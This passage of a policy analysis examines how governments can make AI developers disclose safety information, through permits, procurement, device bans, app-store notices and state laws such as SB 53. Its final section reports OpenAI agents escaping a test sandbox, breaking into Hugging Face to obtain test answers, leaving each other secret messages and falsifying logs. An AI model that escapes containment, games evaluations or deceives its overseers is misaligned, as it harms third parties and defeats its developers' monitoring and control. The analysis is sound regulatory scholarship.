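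Some permit holders refuse to disclose information. The CPUC recorded that, in a case that began in 2019, Uber would not answer several of its questions about sexual assaults on Uber rides, even under seal. Uber said it was protecting victims' privacy, and an AI company might say the same about chat logs. A judge proposed a fine of $59 million and threatened Uber's permits, but the CPUC (2021) settled for $9 million, most of it for victims and safety programmes. Both the commission and Uber's lawyers knew that suspending Uber would have stranded a great many passengers and drivers.

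### Companies based elsewhere

Tesla has had its headquarters in Texas since 2021, but it needs licences from California to make and sell cars in that state. In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023).

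An administrative law judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla dropped the word from its California marketing and kept its licences, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records. Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

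Tesla, an out-of-state company, changed its behaviour to keep a licence, but the dispute was about advertising, not information Tesla had withheld. The case also took more than two years from accusation to outcome, compared with 22 days for Cruise. The DMV used a power to suspend Cruise before holding a hearing, but in Tesla's case the hearing came first. Tesla also had a large factory and many customers in California, so the threat was more serious than it would be for a company with only a website.

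Pony.ai, a robotaxi company that operates mainly in China, is closer to a foreign developer, although it also had a base in California. The DMV suspended its driverless testing permit after a crash in 2021. The next year, the department revoked the company's permit to test with safety drivers because it had failed to monitor those drivers' records. Pony.ai had failed to keep track of safety information rather than to share it, but operating mainly in China did not protect it from losing the permit.

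Nevada's robotaxi rules show how finely a state can adjust a permit. In August 2026, Popa reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (2026) that the regulator had limited Tesla to 10 cars, capped their speed at 45 miles per hour and barred airport pickups. The next day, the state's commissioners approved up to 5,000 Tesla cars in the first 12 months and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). All three companies still need separate permission from the county to serve the airport. A regulator that can shrink a fleet has a threat it can use, because it has an option between a warning and a complete shutdown.

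### Why chatbots are harder

A robotaxi has to use public roads, where the police can tow it away, but a Canadian province mostly cannot block a general-purpose chatbot, which needs no permit. If British Columbia wanted the DMV's powers over OpenAI, its legislature would have to create a licence and then find a way to penalize operating without one.

Online gambling suggests that a province can use permits to impose conditions on foreign companies. Since April 2022, Ontario has required private gambling sites, many of them foreign, to register with its regulator and accept its conditions. Foreign companies registered because doing so let them advertise and take payments openly, while unlicensed gambling is a crime under federal law. Some sites still stayed outside the system. A provincial chatbot licence would have no criminal law behind it, so its effectiveness would depend on how much the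 company wanted to keep its customers in the province.

Suspension would also be much more disruptive for ChatGPT users than it was for robotaxi passengers. When the DMV took a fleet of robotaxis off the road, passengers could call an ordinary taxi. A province that suspended ChatGPT would cut off people who use it every day for work and school, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. The company could reasonably expect the government to hesitate, as California did with Uber. A smaller sanction, such as a freeze on new subscriptions or on sales to schools until the company produced the missing records, would be a more believable threat.

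### Permits that already exist nearby

Insurance regulators have the most developed substitute. American states license insurers, and a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, tells insurers to seek contract terms requiring their AI vendors to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. In December 2025, the association released for comment a draft framework that would have the vendors themselves register with the states. It would cover outside data and models that insurers use to set prices and choose customers. Each state would have to adopt the framework, because the association cannot impose it.

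Florida has done something similar with hurricane models since the 1990s. A state commission examines the models that private firms, most of them from other states, sell to insurers. Its experts visit the modellers and inspect trade secrets in closed sessions. The modellers submit to this because insurers setting hurricane rates must use models the commission has accepted. The same approach could reach an AI developer that sells to insurers, but it would produce evidence only about the insurance model, not about a chatbot user who was threatening to kill someone.

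Professional licensing is less useful for obtaining safety information. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar law that year. A licensing board can question a therapist about how she used a chatbot, but she has never seen the developer's test results. Utah has come closer to a true permit. Its AI office can relax a rule for a company that accepts conditions and oversight, and in January 2026 it let Doctronic, a health chatbot company, renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic has to keep the state informed to keep this exemption, without which it would be breaking the law.

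British Columbia controls access to electricity, which AI companies badly want. Under legislation passed in autumn 2025, large AI and data-centre projects must compete for a limited supply, initially 300 megawatts for AI and 100 megawatts for other data centres over two years. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, opened the first competition in early 2026. Quebec's government also decides which large projects may connect to its grid.

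A province could in principle write a disclosure duty into an electricity connection agreement. But British Columbia designed its rules to ration electricity and gain economically from it, so a company refused a connection for withholding chat records could argue in court that the government was using its authority for an improper purpose. In 2024 the province's Supreme Court upheld a temporary halt to new cryptocurrency connections, but that halt was based on how much electricity the miners would use. The larger difficulty is that OpenAI can serve British Columbians from Texas. Electricity gives the province leverage only over a company that wants to build there, just as OpenAI's talks about a Canadian office mattered only while it wanted one.

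### The case against licensing AI in general

A legislature could avoid these indirect methods by requiring a licence for any powerful AI system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed national licensing to the US Senate in May 2023. Critics can cite his support as a reason for suspicion, because licensing could favour market leaders like OpenAI. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle dozens of provincial and state applications, while a start-up may skip the smaller jurisdictions or give up. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but that would also exempt a small company with a dangerous product.

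Delay is a stronger objection to permits for a province than for a country. Developers release new models every few weeks, and a developer that faced a six-month review in British Columbia could launch everywhere else and leave the province's residents with the old version. Registration would avoid most of the delay. The company could start at once, but it would have to answer questions and could lose its registration for misleading answers. The disadvantage is that the province would learn about some dangers only after people were already using the product.

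Critics also doubt that a province could judge an advanced model. The commission relied on Cruise's own report even for a car accident recorded on video, and testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon requires specialists whom national governments struggle to hire. Checking whether a company has told the truth about an incident is far easier than certifying its product as safe, if someone else, such as the police or another agency, can supply the missing fact. The DMV did not need to understand Cruise's software to see that the company had left out the dragging. But where only the company knows the facts, as with most internal tests, a licence would let the province punish concealment without giving it a reliable way to discover it.

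## 2025 and 2026: purchasing rules, device bans and app stores

Most AI products need no permit, but governments buy many of them. As a customer, a government can ask questions that a regulator may have no power to ask, and the company answers because it wants the sale. If the company refuses, the government can buy from a competitor without having to prove that its laws apply to the company or ask a foreign court for help.

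An American state also has more legal freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, because federal law generally leaves ordinary purchasing decisions to the states. In 1986, however, the US Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was in effect punishing them. In 2000 it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for doing business in Burma, because the law conflicted with sanctions Congress had passed. A state is therefore safest when it asks about the product it is buying. For example, it could easily defend demanding a school chatbot's test results, but would have more trouble defending a refusal to buy office software because the seller had not disclosed a threat from an unrelated user.

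### What a contract can require

In November 2023, the city of San José founded the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local agencies that shares templates for buying and governing AI. Vendors fill out the coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* to describe what their product does, where it is meant to be used, what data it was trained on, how it was tested, and its performance and bias. The coalition says procurement officers should get the completed form before they buy, so that staff who review AI systems can read the answers first.

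An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that their answers would go into a shared registry and might become public. A small town could then read what a company had told San José. Vendors joining the registry also pledge, in the Coalition's words, to "complete and maintain" the form. Maintaining it matters because a developer may replace the model behind a product several times during one contract.

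The vendor fills in the form itself, though, and the form is not a contract. To rely on the answers, an agency has to attach them to the contract, so that a false answer becomes a breach. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* is a step in this direction. Under it, staff examine a vendor's transparency, bias testing, security and training data during the purchase, and use what they learn to set the contract's requirements.

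Quebec's access to information law gives public bodies incident notice and audit rights. A public body that gives personal information to a contractor must have a written contract setting out how the contractor will protect it. The contractor must tell the public body without delay about any breach, or attempted breach, of confidentiality, and must let the body's privacy officer check that it is keeping the information confidential. These duties also apply to contractors outside Quebec, such as an AI company in California, but they concern only confidentiality. If a school's chatbot gave a pupil dangerous advice without leaking personal information, this part of the law would not oblige the vendor to tell the school. A school could write its contract so that the same duties also cover dangerous answers.

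California already has some power to end a contract over non-disclosure. Companies bidding for state technology work must declare on a standard form whether their product includes generative AI, and the state can disqualify bidders that do not. The state's standard technology contract also lets it inspect records directly related to the work and end the contract if the supplier fails to meet any of its terms. If an agency adds a duty to report incidents, it can therefore end the contract when the supplier fails to report one.

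On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which may lead to broader demands. The order gave two state departments 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their policies (Ropes & Gray, *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework*, 2026). The certifications would cover privacy, civil rights and bias (Ticong, *Newsom Orders Stricter AI Safeguards for California State Contracts*, 2026). The order also directs state agencies to reform their rules on which contractors count as responsible (Cleary Gottlieb, *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement*, 2026).

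A company can explain its policy without handing over its test results or incident records, so even a strict version of these certifications would leave out much of what a government might want to know. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) also notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts, so a vendor that sold its product to California before the order may not face the new questions until its contract comes up for renewal.

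No state or province is well known to have dropped an AI vendor for refusing to fill in a form or report an incident. The closest parallel is a federal case. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. The dispute was about how customers could use Anthropic's product rather than about sharing information, but it shows that a large customer may carry out a threat against a vendor. Newsom's order lets California's chief information security officer disregard such federal labels, so a company that one government shuts out may keep another as a customer.

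The absence of cases might mean that vendors answer the questions, or that agencies do not press them. Berlin's education department, for example, missed a chance to press Microsoft when it gave teachers access to Copilot in autumn 2024 without first carrying out the data protection assessment that the law required. Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, writes in her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that she had to ask the department several times afterwards to reduce the risks. The department would have found it easier to get answers from Microsoft before it gave teachers the product.

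A contract also covers only what the government buys. Larkwood, the invented homework company in Oregon, might agree to report every dangerous answer it gave through a school board's account, but the board would have no contractual right to know about the 4,000 families who subscribed at home. A British Columbia ministry that bought ChatGPT for its staff could demand much information about their accounts, but not about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's, which was not a ministry account. The province could have asked for OpenAI's general rule on calling the police as a condition of buying, which is probably the most useful information it could have obtained this way.

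### Banning DeepSeek from government devices

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model in January 2025, and the chatbot's low cost and strong performance made it popular around the world within days. Several governments responded by banning it from government devices. Texas did so on 31 January, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Three states ban DeepSeek use on state devices and networks* (2025), and New York and Virginia followed in February. More than half of US states had already banned TikTok from their devices, according to Government Technology.

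Governor Greg Abbott explained that Texas would not let the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure" through apps that harvest data. A year later, he added more Chinese hardware, software and AI to the state's prohibited technologies list (Governor of Texas, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026).

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin gave more detailed reasons in *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025). He cited security researchers who had found code in DeepSeek's application that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. The iPhone app could also send data without encryption. Cisco, the networking company, had succeeded every time it tried to make the model respond to harmful prompts. Researchers at Wiz, a security firm, had found an exposed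 database with more than a million lines of sensitive information, including chat histories.

On 5 February, British Columbia's chief information officer, Hayden Lansdell, told civil servants that DeepSeek was "an unacceptable risk to government's systems" but did not specify the risks, according to *BC, Canada Ban Public Sector Staff from Using Chinese-Owned DeepSeek AI* (MacLeod, 2025). His office blocked the application the next day. The University of British Columbia then conducted its own review of public information and outside assessments. UBC Today's *Restricting the use of DeepSeek at UBC* (2025) lists the findings, including weak encryption and the logging of users' keystrokes.

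These bans protected government data, as intended, but did not produce any information from DeepSeek. Virginia's order required written reports by 18 February, but only from the state's own agencies, confirming that they had complied. Youngkin set no condition that DeepSeek could meet to have the ban lifted. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise's permits, the company knew that it had to satisfy the department before it could return. Texas's attorney general demanded documents from DeepSeek, but separately from the device ban.

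Virginia learned what it knew about DeepSeek's safety from people who had examined the product without the company's help. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so researchers can test them on their own computers. Wiz also got results faster than any state did, because DeepSeek closed the exposed database soon after Wiz reported it. But researchers could not access the chat logs of DeepSeek's own service after that.

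The US government later went further than the states. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the Department of Homeland Security in late July 2026 ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, and made the order public on 19 October. The ban includes other companies' services built on DeepSeek's models, which agencies will find hard to track, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. An agency can search its phones for an app, but it may not know which model runs a supplier's help-desk chatbot unless the supplier tells it. To enforce such a ban, a government therefore needs a questionnaire like the one the GovAI Coalition uses.

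### Berlin's attempt to use the app stores

DeepSeek has no office in the European Union, but the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still applies because the company offers its service to people there, with an app and app store description in German. The Berlin commissioner's main problem was therefore how to enforce the law.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection objected that DeepSeek sent users' chats, uploaded files and location data to China. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data abroad only if the EU has approved the destination's level of protection or the company provides adequate safeguards. The EU has not approved China. The commissioner announced that on 6 May she had given DeepSeek three choices: withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop the transfers, or meet the legal requirements for them (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection,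 2025).

DeepSeek did none of the three things Commissioner Kamp had asked for, but accounts of its response differ. A Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore says the company ignored her request, while her annual report says it refused. Kamp also said that DeepSeek had been unable to give her office convincing evidence that it protected German users' data, which suggests they had some contact. According to The Edge Singapore, she did not fine the company because she could not have enforced a penalty in China.

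On 27 June she reported DeepSeek as illegal content to the Irish subsidiaries that run Apple's and Google's app stores, under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The data protection authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen worked closely with her on the reports. She also informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the act in Germany.

An Article 16 notice is weaker than an order. Anyone may send one, and the platform must review it promptly and decide what to do. If the platform keeps content that is clearly illegal, it may lose its protection from liability, but establishing whether a transfer of data to China is lawful takes some legal work. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be making such judgments, and warns that a non-binding notice could make an app "illegal" in one EU country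 while it remains acceptable in another.

Google said in August that it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. By the end of the year, both stores had refused. Kamp's annual report says that she would next use the stores' internal complaint procedure, under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, and could then go to an outside dispute settlement body under Article 21. That body's decisions are not binding. Kamp had turned to the stores to get around DeepSeek's absence from Europe, but she cannot fine them under the act because the European Commission and the Irish authorities supervise them.

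South Korea's privacy regulator had more success with DeepSeek than Italy's did. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 on the regulator's recommendation, and the investigation continued during the suspension. In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, without the users' consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the app returned to the stores before the end of the month. The app also disappeared from stores in Italy, but DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it.

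The South Korean case is the best evidence that losing access to app stores can make a foreign developer cooperate. Berlin might not have achieved the same result even if Apple and Google had agreed to its request. South Korea has more than 50 million people and a national regulator that could negotiate the app's return, while Kamp's office was acting for one German Land with the support of three others. The Italian case also suggests that some companies will accept the loss of access.

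### When a customer has leverage

A developer has most reason to answer a government that provides a large part of its income. Few provinces or states provide that much of the biggest AI companies' income. For example, Berlin has about 35,000 teachers, according to its annual report. At Microsoft's usual 2025 list price of $30 per user per month for its full Copilot assistant, licences for all of them would have cost about $12.6 million a year, though the real bill may have been much lower.

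In early slides under the motto "Together we have leverage", the GovAI Coalition estimated that its members served about 100 million people. Berlin has about 3.7 million. If these governments bought together and spent as much per resident as in the Berlin example, they would pay about $340 million a year. Microsoft reported revenue of $281.7 billion for the year to June 2025, and Altman expected OpenAI to end 2025 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year.

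| Purchase at $30 per user per month | Yearly cost | Share of Microsoft's revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue, if it made the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Berlin's teachers | $12.6 million | 0.004% | 0.06% |
| The same spending per resident for 100 million people | $340 million | 0.12% | 1.7% |

Neither company would notice losing Berlin's business. OpenAI would notice losing the larger group, but it might still rather give up 1.7% of its revenue than disclose something that exposed it to lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's view that AI vendors cannot afford to walk away from California is more plausible, because California is a much bigger customer than Berlin and many vendors are much smaller than Microsoft. A company that sells mainly to schools or police forces might depend on a single province.

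Developers want more from governments than revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI offered each US federal agency a year of ChatGPT for $1, presumably expecting other benefits, such as civil servants getting used to the product and a reputation that helps sell it to banks and hospitals. A province that is a well-known customer can therefore have more influence than its spending suggests, especially before a company announces the deal.

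The government also needs a substitute. British Columbia could block DeepSeek overnight because its staff had other chatbots and no important service ran on this one. For the same reason, DeepSeek had little to lose from the ban. If a government has built its benefits system around one model, cancelling would hurt both the company and the government. A government can stay able to switch by requiring suppliers to make their products work with more than one model.

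Governments often buy software from a general supplier, or buy a product built on another company's model. Such resellers may sign a promise to report incidents without having any right to learn about them from the developer. An agency should require the reseller to obtain the same promise from the developer, and to show it before the agency signs. Small resellers may be unable to get such terms from OpenAI or Google, which is one reason for governments to negotiate as a group.

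Joint purchasing makes this practical even for towns that couldn't negotiate alone. By August 2025 the GovAI Coalition had more than 850 member agencies, and its members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which generally let one agency buy on terms that another has negotiated. But members decide separately what to buy. If San José rejects a vendor for leaving questions blank and 800 other agencies accept it, the vendor loses only one customer. The coalition would have far more influence if its members agreed in advance not to buy from any company that refused to answer certain questions.

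### Lost tools and trade retaliation

A ban takes a useful product away from people who have done nothing wrong. This is a particular problem at universities, where a researcher who wants to examine DeepSeek's safety may work on a device on which the university has banned it. Virginia's order allows an exception for public safety purposes if the state's public safety secretary certifies them. A similar exception for security testing would let a government keep an app away from ordinary staff and still be able to study it.

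Retaliation by another country is a larger risk, and two Canadian disputes with the United States give some idea of it. In November 2024, Ontario agreed to pay Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, about C$100 million to connect 15,000 remote homes and businesses. Premier Doug Ford cancelled the contract in March 2025 in response to American tariffs. When his government confirmed the termination that July, it would not say how much the cancellation had cost. The tariffs remained, and the homes and businesses had to wait for another provider.

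Ontario's cancellation of its SpaceX contract showed that a province can give up a large contract with an American technology company for political reasons. It is weak evidence that such pressure would make a company disclose safety information, because Ford was not asking SpaceX for anything it could simply hand over. A company that can win its contract back by producing test results has an easier choice. The cancellation also had consequences beyond the contract. In December 2025 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, included procurement measures in Ontario, Quebec and British Columbia among Washington's complaints before a review of the North American trade agreement.

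The other dispute concerned Canada's digital services tax, a 3% levy on certain revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada announced two days later that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. The Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated that the tax would raise about C$7.2 billion over five years.

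That sum makes the tax an imperfect comparison with a request for safety records, which would do a company little harm unless the records revealed something damaging. The tax was also federal, so Ottawa could withdraw it without asking any province. Ottawa cannot repeal British Columbia's purchasing rules, but it can press the province to relax them if they threaten a trade deal worth far more to the country. A province deciding whether to exclude an American developer would have to consider that pressure as well as the company's reaction.

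TechSpot reported that China objected angrily to the American federal ban on DeepSeek, though an objection does much less economic harm than a tariff. Governments can reduce the risk of retaliation by asking every vendor the same questions instead of naming a company or a country. A disclosure form is harder to call protectionist if Canadian start-ups must complete it too. But if only the largest American developers refused to complete it, the US government might still treat their exclusion as discrimination.

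## September 2025 to November 2026: state laws that require AI companies to report dangers

A government can impose disclosure terms by contract only on companies that want to sell to it. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law that applies to the most advanced AI developers whether or not they sell to the state. It requires them to publish their safety rules and report certain dangers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. None of the three laws requires a company to report a user who is planning a shooting. In August 2026, California officials said their law did not cover a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company.

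### What California requires

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. According to Mission Local, it would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. The law he signed instead, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires neither and took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties section mentions only large ones, so a smaller developer that failed to report one would apparently face no fine under the act.

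A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years. The act sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer can make compliance easier by committing to less in its framework.

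The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

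The act defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

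A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model used internally. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use internally.

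The public cannot obtain any of these submissions under California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines information about the incidents and leaves out names.

The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to foreign regulators. Staff who review chats for threats of ordinary violence might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

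Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Events in 2026 mostly supported this. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). In September, the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised to publish, including on loss of control, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). Outsiders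 could make these accusations because they could compare OpenAI's published promises with its published reports, but they cannot check incident reports this way. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that covers the subject, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law, with additions on incident response, ownership, penalties and oversight. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system. According to PolicyRisk, the office will be able to add reporting duties, such as follow-up reports after an incident.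 California's form requires so little information that this power could make New York's reports much more useful.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, a developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Developers must also report incidents to both offices. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it is not certain.

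The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it does not require developers to publish safety frameworks until 2028, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation.

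| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |
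| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three states set different deadlines and penalties but define a critical safety incident identically. A company that does not have to report an event to California will therefore not have to report it to the other two, unless New York's new office adds to the list of incidents.

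### Developers outside the United States

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based. "Deploying" a model includes letting other people copy it, so a Chinese company that offers its model for download is deploying it. Crowell concludes that the three laws cover every developer whose models people in those states can use, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reads New York's law more narrowly, as covering only activities within the state. On that reading, New York could regulate a chatbot that New Yorkers use but might not be able to regulate tests run in Hangzhou.

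The computing threshold excludes some well-known foreign models. Judging by the model size and amount of training data it published, DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of R1, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold, but outsiders can't always tell because developers don't have to publish how much computing they used.

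No Chinese or other non-US developer is publicly known to have filed an incident report under SB 53. This is weak evidence that any of them broke the law, because the reports are confidential and very few events qualify. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. It noted that Mistral, a French company, and Chinese developers could have had such failures without disclosing them.

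If California sued a company like DeepSeek and won, it would have as much trouble collecting the penalty in China as Berlin's privacy commissioner expected to have. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, so the attorney general cannot use it to remove an app from a store or block a download.

### Passing a report to a foreign province

California's attorney general and emergency office may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The list does not include foreign governments. The act does not expressly forbid California from sending a report to British Columbia, but courts often read a list like this as excluding any recipient it does not name. The act also requires officials to weigh trade secrets and security heavily before they share a report, even with a listed recipient. The list does not apply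 to the quarterly summaries about internal models.

British Columbia could still learn about an incident indirectly. California could send the report to the U.S. federal government, which could inform Ottawa, which could inform the province, but none of them would have to pass it on. The developer could also tell the province directly, since SB 53 does not prohibit that.

In an emergency, the act might even require the developer to inform an authority outside the United States. The 24-hour duty is to inform an appropriate authority, including a police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", and the act doesn't require that authority to be American. If a model was about to cause deaths in Vancouver, the police there would be the obvious choice. But the duty applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, which excludes most of the threats that worry a province.

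### A user who plans an attack

In the earlier example, a man tells a chatbot that he means to attack his old workplace. Staff at the company, a large frontier developer covered by SB 53, read his messages and close his account.

Nobody has tampered with or stolen the model's weights, and the developer has not lost control of the model, which is answering questions as usual. The user may be lying to the company, but the provision on deception concerns a model that deceives its developer. The remaining provision concerns catastrophic harm, and no harm has happened yet.

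Suppose he then shoots several people. The event is too small to qualify because fewer than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. Even if he seriously injured 60, the company would still have nothing to report, because the model would not have helped with a listed weapon, committed the crime itself or escaped anyone's control. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

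OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, but the law would not have required the company to report it to anyone even if it had been in force. The safety framework that the law requires companies to publish would not have helped much either, because it has to cover only catastrophic risks and can leave out the company's rule on when to call the police. Canadian proposals for a duty to report threats address this gap.

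### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

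Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only kind of critical safety incident that could still apply is deception by a model, which has three requirements.

One requirement is that the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Strong evidence of deception came in late August, when the research nonprofit METR published findings that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

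The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to see whether its agents would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena's view that the break-in arguably meets this requirement therefore fits the text better than KQED's view that the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest requirement to meet, because an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass death. But one could reasonably argue that the incident met it, because these agents had carried out unsupervised cyberattacks and escaped their developer's control, and both are on the act's list of catastrophic behaviour. Although they had not caused damage on the necessary scale, this part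 of the definition requires only a materially increased risk of it.

California did not accept that argument. On 10 August, before METR published its findings about the logs, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

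OpenAI is not known to have filed a report under SB 53, although a spokesperson said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. Most of what the public learned came from OpenAI and from investigators it had given access. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, even though OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem.

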